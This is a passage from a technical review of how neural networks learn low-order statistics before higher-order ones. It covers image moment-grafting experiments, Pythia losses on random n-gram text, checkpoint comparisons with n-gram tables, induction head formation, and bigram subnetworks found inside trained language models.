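Random starting weights could cause the bias, because a neuron that adds up many pixels with random weights receives a roughly Gaussian signal whatever the picture shows. Refinetti and colleagues tested this with a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. It started with large, strongly correlated weights but went through the same stages, only faster.

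They also analysed a single neuron that had to separate two classes of points. Its weights first lined up with the difference between the class means, then adjusted for the covariances, and finally used higher-order statistics to approach the best possible boundary. Its boundary was a straight line throughout, so the statistics that determined the neuron's function became more complex while the function itself did not. The distributional simplicity bias is therefore distinct from the idea that networks learn linear functions before nonlinear ones. The philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, likewise argue that explaining why a network succeeds on new images requires the statistical structure of the images as well as the functions available to the network.

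Two networks can each get 30 per cent of the photographs right while making different mistakes. So the matching curves show that low-order statistics are enough to reach a certain accuracy, but not that a network trained on photographs used them to reach it. To find out whether it did, researchers have to test that network.

### Why low orders might come first

Belrose and colleagues motivate the order with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. For a single input x with mean μ, a network's average loss is

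L(μ) + L″(μ)m₂/2 + L‴(μ)m₃/6 + L⁗(μ)m₄/24 + …,

where L is the loss as a function of the input and mₖ is the average of (x − μ)ᵏ. The first term depends on the data only through the mean. The next adds the variance, and later terms add higher-order statistics. With many inputs, the second-order term includes the covariance of every pair. If the terms up to second order make up nearly all of the loss, changing the third-order statistics of the data will hardly affect it.

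The divisors (2, 6, 24 and so on) grow quickly, so high-order terms should contribute little before training unless the derivatives are unusually large. Training changes the derivatives to fit the data, which can make the high-order terms important. Belrose and colleagues expect the terms to become important roughly in order, starting with the second-order term.

This is an intuition rather than a proof. The number of statistics also grows quickly with their order. The 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph form about 4.7 million pairs and 4.8 billion triples. Belrose and colleagues argue that if the values are independent, the individual moments shrink fast enough to offset this growth, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent.

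### Grafting and deleting statistics

If a network uses only low-order statistics, giving pictures of dogs the low-order statistics of goldfish pictures should make it classify them as goldfish. It should also still recognise goldfish pictures after all their higher-order information is removed.

Belrose and colleagues call the first change grafting, and one of their examples starts with a photograph of a Pekinese dog. They adjusted each colour value at each position separately. For example, a pixel that is redder than in 70 per cent of dog pictures gets the red value that exceeds 70 per cent of goldfish pictures at the same position. The result is still obviously a dog, with slightly reddish fur on darker grass.

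A second method also grafts the covariances. For a single pixel, it would use the rule

new value = target mean + (target spread / original spread) × (old value − original mean).

A brightness of 120 in a class with mean 100 and standard deviation 20 becomes 170 in a class with mean 140 and standard deviation 30, because its distance from the mean is multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviations, 30/20. For a whole picture, a matrix replaces this ratio so that the correlations between pixels change too. The method comes from optimal transport theory and makes the smallest average change that produces the required statistics.

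Belrose and colleagues deleted higher-order information by sampling from the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most random distribution with the chosen low-order statistics. For the three coins labelled by whether the number of heads is odd, this method would produce independent fair coins for both labels. For images, the maximum-entropy distribution with a given mean and covariance is a Gaussian. Handwritten digits generated from means and covariances are easy to read, but CIFAR-10 pictures generated the same way look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs.

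Gaussian samples can include impossible brightness values, which a network might respond to in unexpected ways. Belrose and colleagues therefore also generated images with values inside the valid range. Some of these images also matched third-order statistics.

The researchers trained several sizes of two architectures, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and the transformer Swin V2, for 65,536 steps. The data were CIFAR-10, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, photographs of house numbers, and CIFARNet, a new set of 200,000 larger photographs. They also trained a third architecture with stochastic gradient descent to check that the optimiser was not responsible for the results.

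The grafted pictures were scored by how often a network chose the target class. Guessing would score 10 per cent, and a network that confidently recognised the original object would score close to zero. On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt reached more than 40 per cent after 1,024 steps when both means and covariances had been grafted. Adjusting each colour value separately had its largest effect at around 512 steps. A network at that stage still misclassifies many ordinary photographs, so these figures are more impressive than they may seem.

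As expected, accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on synthetic images that matched only first-order statistics than on those that also matched the covariances. On some datasets, certain networks briefly classified images with independently sampled pixels more accurately than they classified real photographs. This may be because independent variations largely cancel out across an image, leaving its overall colours closer to the class average than those of most photographs.

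Network size made little difference, but the dataset mattered. On the house-number images, no network did better than chance on the first-order versions, probably because digits of every class appear in so many colours and fonts.

### What it means when sensitivity declines

Networks later became much less sensitive to low-order statistics, and their accuracy on the altered images often ended below chance. The decline was small for handwritten digits and clothing, where pictures made from low-order statistics alone look realistic.

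For grafted images, a decline is weak evidence that the network lost anything. In the edited Pekinese picture, the colours favour "goldfish" and the shapes favour "dog". As the network learns about shapes, it can switch its answer to "dog" even if the colours add as much to the score for "goldfish" as before, which would be abandonment only in the weakest sense.

Synthetic images are a better test because they contain no dog to compete with the goldfish. Accuracy fell on these too, but the missing structure can itself affect the network's answer. For example, a trained network might associate smooth pictures without clear edges with one class. It would then systematically misclassify Gaussian images even if it still contained a usable record of the class colours.

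Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks retain the performance they share with a linear classifier. This finding is compatible with the decline because Nakkiran and colleagues tested ordinary examples, where simple and complex evidence usually agree, whereas Belrose and colleagues created images in which the two conflict or one is missing.

The task also affects whether performance on simplified data gets worse. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a network to remove noise from greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. For about 1,000 steps, it did equally well on real pictures and on Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance. After that, it improved on real pictures, while its performance on the Gaussian images levelled off rather than declining. The network may have stayed good at using pairwise correlations because they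 remain useful for removing noise and because the task has no class label that other evidence could change.

### Swapping or removing the other statistics

Researchers can also change the higher-order statistics without changing the low-order ones. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) does this by treating images as sums of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. In textures that have the same statistics everywhere, the amplitudes determine the pairwise correlations, and only the phases carry higher-order information such as edges.

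Ricci and colleagues trained a two-layer network to distinguish cotton from lace, then tested it on patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. At first, the network did about as well on these as on normal patches, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later, it did worse on the swapped patches, which showed it had begun to use the phases.

They also found that amplitudes can help a network learn from phases even when the amplitudes carry no information about the class. In natural images, slow waves are much stronger than fast ones. Without this imbalance, a simple network with N inputs needs on the order of N³ examples to learn from phases alone, but with it the number can be nearly proportional to N. As with staircase functions, simple structure can make complex structure easier to find, but here the network can't use the simple structure alone to classify images.

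If networks depend on low-order statistics early in training, removing that information should slow them down. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, tested this by editing the training images so that every class had the same mean. This slowed learning in every architecture they tried. They then made the covariances equal as well, which slowed simple networks even more. But after about 16 passes through the data, the loss of modern ConvNeXt and Swin networks suddenly dropped, eventually below that of networks trained on the original images.

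The method applied a different transformation to each class, which left a class-specific trace in the higher-order statistics, and the more capable networks learned to detect it. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring". Removing information from some statistics can therefore add information to others, and an experimenter may mistake the effect of the added information for the effect of the removal.

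Biderman and colleagues point to a possibly related bias in OpenFold, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The model seems to learn the spatial dimensions one after another, and its early predictions resemble its final ones projected into fewer dimensions. It is still unclear which theory of simplicity bias, if any, explains this.

### Word sequences as moments

Word and word-pair frequencies are low-order statistics, like the means and covariances of images. Belrose and colleagues proved that this correspondence extends to n-grams of any length. Their example has a vocabulary of two words, "apple" and "pear". Each word becomes a pair of numbers, (1, 0) for "apple" and (0, 1) for "pear", so "apple apple pear" becomes

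(1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1).

The second number is 1 if the first word is "pear" and 0 otherwise. The fifth is 1 if the third word is "apple" and 0 otherwise. Their product is 1 only if both are 1, so its average over many texts is the probability that a text has "pear" first and "apple" third. An average of a product is called a moment, and this one is second-order because the product has two factors.

The same argument works for any number of words. The product of three of the numbers is 1 only when all three words appear, so its average is the frequency of that combination. Squaring a number doesn't change it, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so every moment is the frequency of some combination of words. Language models convert these zeros and ones linearly into shorter vectors. Therefore, if two collections of text have the same n-gram frequencies up to some order, their converted vectors also have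 the same moments up to that order.

This definition of an n-gram includes words that are not next to each other, such as "the" followed two places later by "dog". Belrose and colleagues left such n-grams out of their experiments because including them would have required too much memory. Their bigram texts match the frequencies of neighbouring pairs but not all second-order statistics, so the theorem parallels the image case more closely than the experiments do.

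### Pythia on randomly generated text

The maximum-entropy text is a series of independently drawn tokens if only the unigram frequencies are fixed, and a Markov chain if the frequencies of neighbouring pairs are fixed. Belrose and colleagues computed both sets of frequencies from the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, and used them to generate sequences of 2,049 tokens. They then measured the loss on these sequences at checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

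The loss on unigram and bigram text fell steeply at first and reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000 and fell again. Training runs with different random seeds gave very similar curves. On text generated from three-token and four-token frequencies, the loss never rose, although it levelled off for a while on the three-token text.

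Learning word pairs would be enough to raise a model's loss on unigram text. In such text, "Obama" is no more likely after "Barack" than after any other word. A model that gives "Obama" a probability of 0.5 after "Barack" has to roughly halve the probability of everything else, which adds about 0.69 to its loss almost every time "Barack" appears. The better a model predicts real English, the more mistakes of this kind it makes. Similarly, learning longer patterns can raise the loss on bigram text.

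Belrose and colleagues attribute the later fall in loss to in-context learning. To test this, they measured the loss at each position in a sequence, using six checkpoints of the largest model. Early in training, the loss was about the same at every position. Later in training, it decreased along the sequence, so the model was adapting to the strange text as it processed more of it.

Adaptation explains the timing of the recovery in loss better for unigram text than for bigram text. On unigram text, some adaptation was visible by step 1,000, when the loss began to fall again. On bigram text, it appeared only after step 8,000, so something else, perhaps better knowledge of rare word pairs, may have started the recovery. However, six checkpoints are too few to date the change precisely.

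In smaller models, the loss on these texts rose again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that all the models learn n-gram statistics early, that more sophisticated features later displace these statistics in smaller models, and that larger models have enough capacity to retain both. If so, larger models would be more likely to contain the early strategy in latent form.

The same curves could also mean that larger models are better at in-context learning and stay better at it. Belrose and colleagues reported losses by position only for the largest model, so their data do not separate the two explanations. Researchers could check whether, late in the text, the small models had stopped adapting or were adapting to less accurate frequencies. The first result would suggest that the models had lost in-context learning, and the second that they had lost n-gram knowledge.

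### Copies of text with limited interactions

Counting combinations of words quickly becomes impractical as the combinations get longer. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks designed so that their depth limits how many words can interact. They mainly studied masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it.

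In the phrase "hot ___ stand", "hot" and "stand" each make some words more likely to fill the blank. A network that can only add these two effects captures only interactions between the hidden word and one visible word at a time. But "dog" is likely mainly because "hot" and "stand" occur together, which is an interaction among three words.

Rende and colleagues used a simplified form of attention whose weights do not depend on the input. A single layer can only add the separate effects of words. They stacked layers and squared the signals between them. Squaring a sum multiplies its terms together, so two layers can capture interactions among three words. In general, n layers can capture interactions among up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 words, which is 9 for four layers and 33 for six.

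To make the copies, they started with real texts and repeatedly replaced words according to these networks' predictions. A copy from the four-layer network includes the words "could not play in the park with flowers pretty". They then trained ordinary transformers on real text and tested them on the copies.

On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the loss on all the copies fell together at first. It levelled off after roughly 10,000 steps on the third-order copy and 30,000 on the ninth-order copy, but was still falling at 100,000 steps on the copy that allowed interactions among 33 words. Rende and colleagues found similar results with Wikipedia text and with a small model that predicts the next word.

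An experiment on artificial sequences, in which tokens interacted in groups of four, shows what may happen inside the network. A three-layer version of the simplified network paused at the best second-order solution and then at the best third-order one. Its layers changed in order from last to first. The last layer remained part of the later solutions, so the network extended its early strategy instead of replacing it.

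The loss on the simplest text levelled off without rising, unlike in the Pythia tests. This may be because the copies were closer to real text. Even the third-order copy includes relationships between distant words, which the bigram text lacks. The copies also began as real stories, and Rende and colleagues could not rule out that traces of the originals remained after the replacements. The order of learning was the same in both experiments, but it is still unclear whether language models generally get worse at predicting simple text.

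### Why renewed success need not be an old strategy

Pythia's early checkpoints did equally well at every position in unigram text, as expected from a unigram strategy, which ignores context. When Pythia improved on this text a second time, later in training, the models did better as they read more of it. That requires a computation the early models did not have, so the second improvement does not seem to be a simple return to the early strategy.

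That computation could still use the old parameters. A model might detect that the text is random and give more weight to word frequencies stored since early training. Or it might count the words in the text itself, much as Edelman and colleagues' small transformers did. Both approaches work on unigram text. A token that makes up 5 per cent of the text appears about 100 times in a sequence of 2,049, so a model can estimate its frequency well without having stored it.

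A model is less likely to predict bigram text only by counting pairs within the sequence, because most pairs are too rare in a single sequence. A model that predicts this text well probably uses pair frequencies from its training data, but it could have relearned them in other layers since the early phase of training.

Researchers could test whether a model counts words in the text it is given or relies on stored frequencies by generating text with altered frequencies, for example by swapping common and rare words. A model that only counts would eventually do as well on this text as on text with the original frequencies, while one that relies on stored frequencies would do worse. The test would not show when the model stored those frequencies.

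Accuracy on an artificial test can also fall and recover while a language model steadily gets better at predicting ordinary text. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes this in the Pythia model with 160 million parameters. On a test with two possible answers, the model's accuracy fell below chance after step 1,000 and then recovered. Over the same period, its loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000. The recovery in accuracy therefore does not mean that the model returned to an earlier state.

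Belrose and colleagues measured only the models' outputs, which can't show that an early strategy has resurfaced. Other researchers have found subnetworks inside trained models that make bigram predictions, as a later section describes.

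## Language-model checkpoints compared with n-gram predictions

Tests on randomly generated text show that a language model can use n-gram statistics, but they do not show how much these statistics determine its predictions on ordinary writing. To measure this, researchers take real sentences that the model has not seen and compare the probability a checkpoint gives each chosen word with the probability calculated from n-gram counts in the training corpus. Repeating this comparison for many checkpoints and several values of n shows which n-gram table the model most resembles at each point in training.

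The usual measure of resemblance is the correlation between the two sets of log-probabilities, which can be perfect even if the probabilities are far apart. For example, a checkpoint might give three words probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 where the bigram table gives 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001. The correlation is 1 because each of the model's log-probabilities is half the bigram table's. The measure also uses only the probabilities of the word that came next. If the shop text continued with "unlocked", the comparison would not show whether the model gave a higher probability to "Obama" or "Levine".

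Even a perfect model's predictions would correlate somewhat with word frequency, because common words are more likely in most contexts. A moderate correlation is therefore weak evidence of a unigram strategy. The evidence is much stronger if the correlation peaks and then falls while the model keeps improving.

### Early evidence

*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) compared the predictions of two transformers and two LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with unigram and bigram probabilities. The comparison used KL divergence, which takes every possible next token into account. All four models first approached the unigram frequencies, then moved away from them and towards the bigram probabilities, and finally moved away from those too. During the unigram phase, the models predicted some rare words worse than random guessing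 would. Guessing from a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens gives each token a probability of 1 in 30,000, and words such as "lollipop" occur less often than that.

*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) used 67 tests in which a model must give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Early in training, a small GPT-2 model succeeded and failed on many of the same tests as a unigram model. It then most resembled models that use the preceding words but ignore their order, and later it resembled n-gram models more closely. On some tests, its accuracy was high at first and then collapsed. One of these tests could be solved by preferring words like "she" to words like "herself", so a model could lose accuracy by giving up a crude rule that happened to work.

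*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) extended the comparison to sequences of five tokens. Across five GPT-2 runs, the models were most similar to a unigram table at around step 1,000, then to tables for two, three, four and five tokens, in that order. Their generated text also became more complex. At step 100, 99.8 per cent of generated tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000, 86.5 per cent of completions contained the phrase "of the first".

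The five runs were most alike when their predictions matched the unigram frequencies. They then diverged until their predictions were close to those of the five-token table, and partly converged again as training continued.

### The same order in different architectures

The largest study of this kind is *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025). It covers 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on either the Pile or OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

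Most of the models were transformers, but Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 new models to compare architectures: six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models. Mamba and RWKV do not use standard attention, and instead carry a running summary of the text from one token to the next. Models with the same random seed were trained on the same text in the same order, regardless of architecture.

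The test words came from 77,999 sentences that did not appear in either corpus. Each was at least the fifth word in its sentence, so there was enough context for a five-word sequence. For sequences missing from the corpus, Michaelov and colleagues used the simple backoff rule with a factor of 0.4.

In every group of models, the correlation with unigram probability peaked first, followed by those with progressively longer sequences. The correlations with shorter sequences fell as those with longer ones rose. From step 80 onwards, the correlation between any two of the 18 new models was at least 0.93, even if they had different architectures. The order of the peaks therefore does not depend on attention, and Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be its main cause. However, the Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and were trained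 on only about 2 billion tokens, so the evidence for large models comes entirely from transformers.

The peaks might simply reflect similar accuracy. Longer n-grams generally predict better, so an improving model has to match the accuracy of each n-gram table in turn, and it might resemble each one most closely at that moment for that reason alone. Choshen and colleagues have some evidence against this from grammar tests. Neural models were most similar to each other when their average accuracy was about equal, but a neural model was not most similar to a 5-gram model when their average accuracy was about equal.

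Correlations with short sequences fell further in larger models. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have to keep relying on simple statistics because they have less capacity, while larger ones can learn more complex relationships. This concerns which strategy is dominant, so it is compatible with Belrose and colleagues' suggestion that larger models retain n-gram statistics.

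### What "up to 98 per cent" means

Michaelov and colleagues also report that three simple heuristics explain up to 98 per cent of the variance in the models' predictions: a word's unigram probability, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. They measured similarity by representing words as vectors and comparing each word's vector with the average vector of its context. In the shop text, "shop" and "opened" would make "customers" a closer match than "lollipop", regardless of word order.

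They combined the heuristics in a linear regression,

log P(model) = a + b₁ log P(unigram) + b₂ log P(5-gram) + b₃ (similarity),

and fitted it separately at each checkpoint. The regression accounted for the most variance at the moment when the unigram effect was strongest, between 86 and 98 per cent depending on the model. At that point, the models had barely begun to use context, so word frequency was enough to predict most of their behaviour. The figure then fell sharply. In models with fewer than about 500 million parameters, it levelled off, and even in the largest models it never dropped below 50 per cent after the first steps of training.

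The regressions worked almost equally well on 39,474 held-out words, and counting n-grams in the other corpus made little difference. The models' predictions therefore reflect statistics common to both English corpora.

The heuristics could explain half the variance and still miss most of a model's knowledge of facts and grammar. Much of the variation between words comes from some words being more common than others, and that knowledge could account for only a small share of the variance. The largest Pythia models were already outperforming smaller ones on standard benchmarks while the heuristics were becoming worse at explaining their predictions. The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ also change between checkpoints, so no single formula describes a model throughout training.

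These weights went through three phases. First, the unigram weight rose while the 5-gram weight stayed at or slightly below zero. Then the unigram weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose. Finally, all the weights began to stabilise. The similarity weight appeared early and remained, so the models also used information that short word sequences do not capture.

### The influence of word frequency late in training

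The unigram weight did not return to zero. Late in training, if two words had the same 5-gram probability and fitted the context equally well, the models still tended to give the more common word a higher probability. For example, if b₁ were 0.2 and one word were 100 times as common as the other, the model would give the more common word a probability about 2.5 times as high (100^0.2 ≈ 2.5).

Michaelov and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards common words that persists after the models have learned longer patterns. The bias could be a remnant of the early unigram strategy, but a model without such a remnant might behave in the same way. Counts of rare five-word sequences are unreliable, so if a context appears only twice in the corpus, a good predictor should also factor in how common each word is, as classical interpolation does. This sensible adjustment would appear in the regression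 as a unigram effect.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at words whose preceding context occurs thousands of times in the corpus. The 5-gram estimate is reliable for these words, so a unigram effect that only corrects for sparse counts should nearly disappear, while a real bias should remain. Even a real bias could come from parameters that formed late in training.

### When induction heads form

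N-gram tables describe a whole corpus, so they can't capture copying from the current text. Olsson and colleagues tracked copying in 34 transformers during training by measuring how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 early in training, then rose abruptly to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, which corresponds to a probability about 1.5 times as high for the correct token. It then stayed at that level in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a bump. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed none of these changes.

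Changes in individual predictions also fit a copying strategy. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing the name "Dursleys" when it was repeated. But they became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads caused the improvement by changing the architecture so that each attention head could match positions using a mixture of the current token and the one before it. This removes the need for an earlier layer to copy information about the previous token. One-layer models with this change learned to benefit from long contexts, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than usual. This is good evidence that small models need this kind of matching to improve. In large models, something else that develops at the same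 time could be partly responsible, and Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for dating the change.

Induction heads probably form after the unigram and bigram phases. Chang, Tu and Bergen's models were closest to unigram predictions after about 33 million tokens, and the Pythia models predicted random unigram and bigram text best within about their first 0.5 billion. Both figures are well below 2.5 billion tokens. In *Birth of a Transformer*, a small model also learned global bigrams before copying. It is less clear whether induction heads form before or after the peaks for sequences of three to five words.

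Comparisons between model families are only approximate, because the timing depends on the training set-up. The models trained on OpenWebText went through the n-gram phases in fewer steps than the Pythia models, even though each of their steps contained only a quarter as many tokens. Context length can matter too. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a minimal copying task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

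### How gradual changes become abrupt

A network's behaviour can improve abruptly even if no single part of it changes abruptly, partly because several heads can add to the score of the same token. Suppose a rival token's score leads the copied token's by 4, and eight heads each gradually increase their contribution to the copied token from 0 to 1. The copied token's probability against its rival rises from 12 per cent when each head has reached 0.25 to 88 per cent when each has reached 0.75, so most of the visible change happens in the middle of a steady process.

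Interactions between parts can have a similar effect. If copying needs three parts and its strength is the product of their strengths, it has 12.5 per cent of its full strength when each part is at 50 per cent, and 73 per cent when each is at 90 per cent. The parts also speed up each other's learning, as in the two-layer linear network, which makes the change even sharper.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* provides evidence for both effects in a small transformer that had to copy labels from its context. Several of the eight second-layer heads became strong induction heads, and their contributions added together. The strongest head alone could reach about 98 per cent accuracy, and so could the other seven together. The researchers then fixed some of the network's internal signals throughout training to see how the remaining parts developed. They identified three components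 that improved smoothly but whose interaction could explain the sudden drop in loss.

Barez and colleagues attribute the abrupt change in this experiment mainly to the combined effect of many heads. But networks trained with only one active second-layer head also improved suddenly, though somewhat later, so an abrupt change does not require several heads. The interaction between components is probably the better explanation here. Muşat and colleagues' results also suggest that a few quantities can be enough, since only three dimensions of the parameter space accounted for the emergence of an induction head in their task.

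The overlap between heads also makes it harder to tell whether a network has kept a strategy. The weaker heads could copy, but ablating any one of them had almost no effect on accuracy. The researchers found this ability only when they switched off all the second-layer heads except one. Removing one component at a time could similarly miss an early n-gram strategy that the network still has.

### Suppressing an early attention pattern

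Comparing checkpoints shows the order in which strategies appear, but not whether an early one helps or hinders later ones. To test this, researchers have to prevent an early strategy from forming and see what happens next. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) does this with a grammatical attention pattern in BERT, a masked language model.

In this pattern, certain attention heads specialise in grammatical relationships, such as the link between an adjective and its noun. Chen and colleagues tracked how often the attention patterns correctly identified the word that each word depends on. This score rose abruptly during a steep drop in the loss. Soon afterwards, the model began to do much better on grammar tests. The order suggests that the attention pattern makes the grammatical ability possible, but both could have a common cause.

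Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words).

A positive λ penalises the pattern, and a negative one rewards it. When the pattern was suppressed throughout training, the model never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities and ended with a higher loss. When it was encouraged throughout, the model improved faster at first but was worse later.

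The suppressed model also had a separate early drop in loss around 6,000 steps, and was briefly ahead of the ordinary model. Chen and colleagues conclude that it had learned an alternative strategy, which normally has to compete with the grammatical pattern. To get the benefit of both, they suppressed the pattern for only the first 3,000 steps. The resulting model outperformed the ordinary one at 100,000 steps, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When suppression continued after the alternative strategy emerged, the model performed worse and had trouble learning the grammatical pattern even after the penalty ended.

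So the attention pattern was necessary for some later abilities, but it could hold others back if it formed too soon. Similarly, the early terms of a staircase function help a network learn the later ones, while the unigram solution may be an obstacle for transformers trained on Markov chains.

The experiment is less decisive about grammar. Grammatically linked words are often close together and informative about each other's meaning, so the penalty may have blocked useful information that has little to do with syntax. A control model with a similar penalty on equally close but unrelated words would help to rule this out. The experiment also does not directly test n-gram strategies. To test them, researchers would have to suppress bigram predictions early in training and see whether longer patterns or induction heads formed sooner, later or not at all.

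### Simple patterns or frequent ones

The n-gram phases could reflect a preference for simple patterns or, as Biderman and colleagues suggest, for frequent ones. These explanations are hard to tell apart in ordinary text because a shorter sequence is both simpler and at least as frequent as any longer sequence that contains it. "Barack Obama", for example, occurs at least as often as "Barack Obama said".

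There is strong evidence that frequency affects the order in which models learn words. In Chang and Bergen's models, a word's frequency alone explained 91 to 94 per cent of the variation in when the model learned it, against about 1 per cent for children. Chang, Tu and Bergen found that models also learned frequent tokens more stably and were less likely to get worse at predicting them later. These comparisons are mostly between single words, which are equally simple in the relevant sense, so they show that frequency has an effect even when simplicity does not vary.

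Mathematical models provide evidence that simplicity matters as well as frequency. In the staircase experiments, every term contributed to the label of every example, so the simple terms were no more frequent than the complex ones. The network still learned first the terms that introduced fewer new variables. Frequency alone can't explain that result, but it is unclear how much each factor contributes in natural language.

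To separate them, researchers could add invented words to an ordinary training corpus. For a pair pattern, one invented word would determine the next. For a triple pattern, the next word would depend on the previous two together:

| Previous two words | Next word |
|---|---|
| zib kel | mip |
| zib kol | mup |
| zob kel | mup |
| zob kol | mip |

Either of the two previous words alone leaves "mip" and "mup" equally likely, so a bigram strategy would be no better than guessing. The researchers would include frequent and rare versions of both patterns, for example with 10,000 and 100 occurrences of each context, and record when the model learned each one. They would also need the same number of contexts for pairs and triples, so that neither was more frequent overall.

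The two explanations make different predictions:

| What determines the order | Frequent triple and rare pair | Pair and triple with equal frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone | Triple first | About the same time |
| Simplicity alone | Pair first | Pair first |
| Both | Depends on the difference in frequency | Pair first |

Barez and colleagues note that researchers rarely manipulate training data at realistic scales because of the cost. This experiment would cost relatively little, since even small models go through the n-gram phases and the invented words would make up a tiny part of the corpus. Given the existing evidence, both factors probably matter. If so, the experiment could measure how much more often a triple has to appear than a pair for a model to learn both equally early.

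## Early heuristics found inside trained networks

Language models soon stop predicting like bigram tables, but comparing their outputs with n-gram counts can't show whether the bigram strategy is still inside them. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out.

Researchers can look for a small subnetwork that follows the early strategy by searching for a mask, which switches each parameter on or off. They can then ablate this subnetwork and see what the full network loses. They can also replace the output layer and train only the new one to give the early strategy's answers. If a simple output layer can do this, the rest of the network still contains the information the strategy needs.

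Masks and new output layers can both recover a strategy that the network never uses, because searching for them is a kind of training. For example, ten random numbers between −1 and 1 have 1,024 subsets, and at least one usually adds up to within 0.01 of a target such as 0.5. There are far more possible masks over hundreds of millions of random parameters. Ablation can't create a strategy in this way, but it can damage a network for reasons largely unrelated to the strategy.

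### Bigram subnetworks in language models

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for the bigram strategy in eight Pythia and GPT-2 models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They kept the parameters fixed and trained one extra number for each, which a sigmoid function converted into a mask value between 0 (off) and 1 (on). The search minimised

error in matching the bigram probabilities + λ × average mask value.

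A larger λ penalises active parameters more and so gives a smaller subnetwork. The sigmoid became steeper during the search, until nearly every mask value was close to 0 or 1.

In each model, the best subnetwork's log-probabilities correlated with the bigram table's at 0.961 to 0.987, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. The correlation stopped improving at about 10 million active parameters, regardless of model size. Much smaller subnetworks also correlated strongly with the table. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with about 1.4 million parameters, or 0.17 per cent of those outside the embeddings, reached 0.959. It generated text that included "the most of the most popular in the first time". This subnetwork had more parameters in the first feed-forward layer than in any other layer.

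Chang and Bergen repeated the search at checkpoints throughout training. In Pythia 1B, the subnetworks matched the bigram table best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model most resembled it. The model therefore seems to have continued learning word pairs after its output began to reflect other strategies.

The bigram strategy then became more spread out. A 500,000-parameter subnetwork could reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training (step 143,000). By then, almost 18 per cent of the parameters in the main bigram subnetwork were in attention layers. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly reused the original parameters for subtler predictions, which made the bigram information harder to separate.

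The bigram strategy therefore seems to remain latent in the finished model, though it is less clear whether its original implementation survived. Chang and Bergen trained a new mask for each checkpoint and compared the masks' sizes and layers, but did not check whether the masks contained the same parameters. Applying the mask from step 4,000 to the finished model would test this directly.

### What the same search finds in random networks

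The masks never switched off the embeddings, the parameters that turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into scores at the output. Pythia 1B has about 200 million of these, roughly 150 times as many as there are parameters in its 0.17 per cent subnetwork. To see how much they contribute, Chang and Bergen ran the search on partly or completely random networks, this time with no penalty on size. The table gives the correlations with the bigram table:

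| Network | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.964 | 0.987 |
| Random throughout | 0.787 | 0.896 |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 |
| Trained embeddings, all layers switched off (no search) | 0.305 | 0.628 |

With trained embeddings, random layers did as well as trained ones, so a high correlation is not enough to show that training stored word pairs in the layers. The embeddings can't produce a high correlation alone, since it was much lower with every layer switched off. In the shop-text example, the direct path from input to output supplied "Obama" after "Barack", but in these models it seems to need the layers to make good bigram predictions.

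The controls omit an important test, a search for equally small subnetworks in random layers with trained embeddings. With no penalty on size, the search keeps about half of the parameters, which gives it a lot of freedom. It might fail in random layers if it could keep only 0.17 per cent. Small subnetworks did match the bigram table less well at step 0, but the embeddings were also random then, so some of the improvement up to step 4,000 could be due to better embeddings.

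### A foundation still in use

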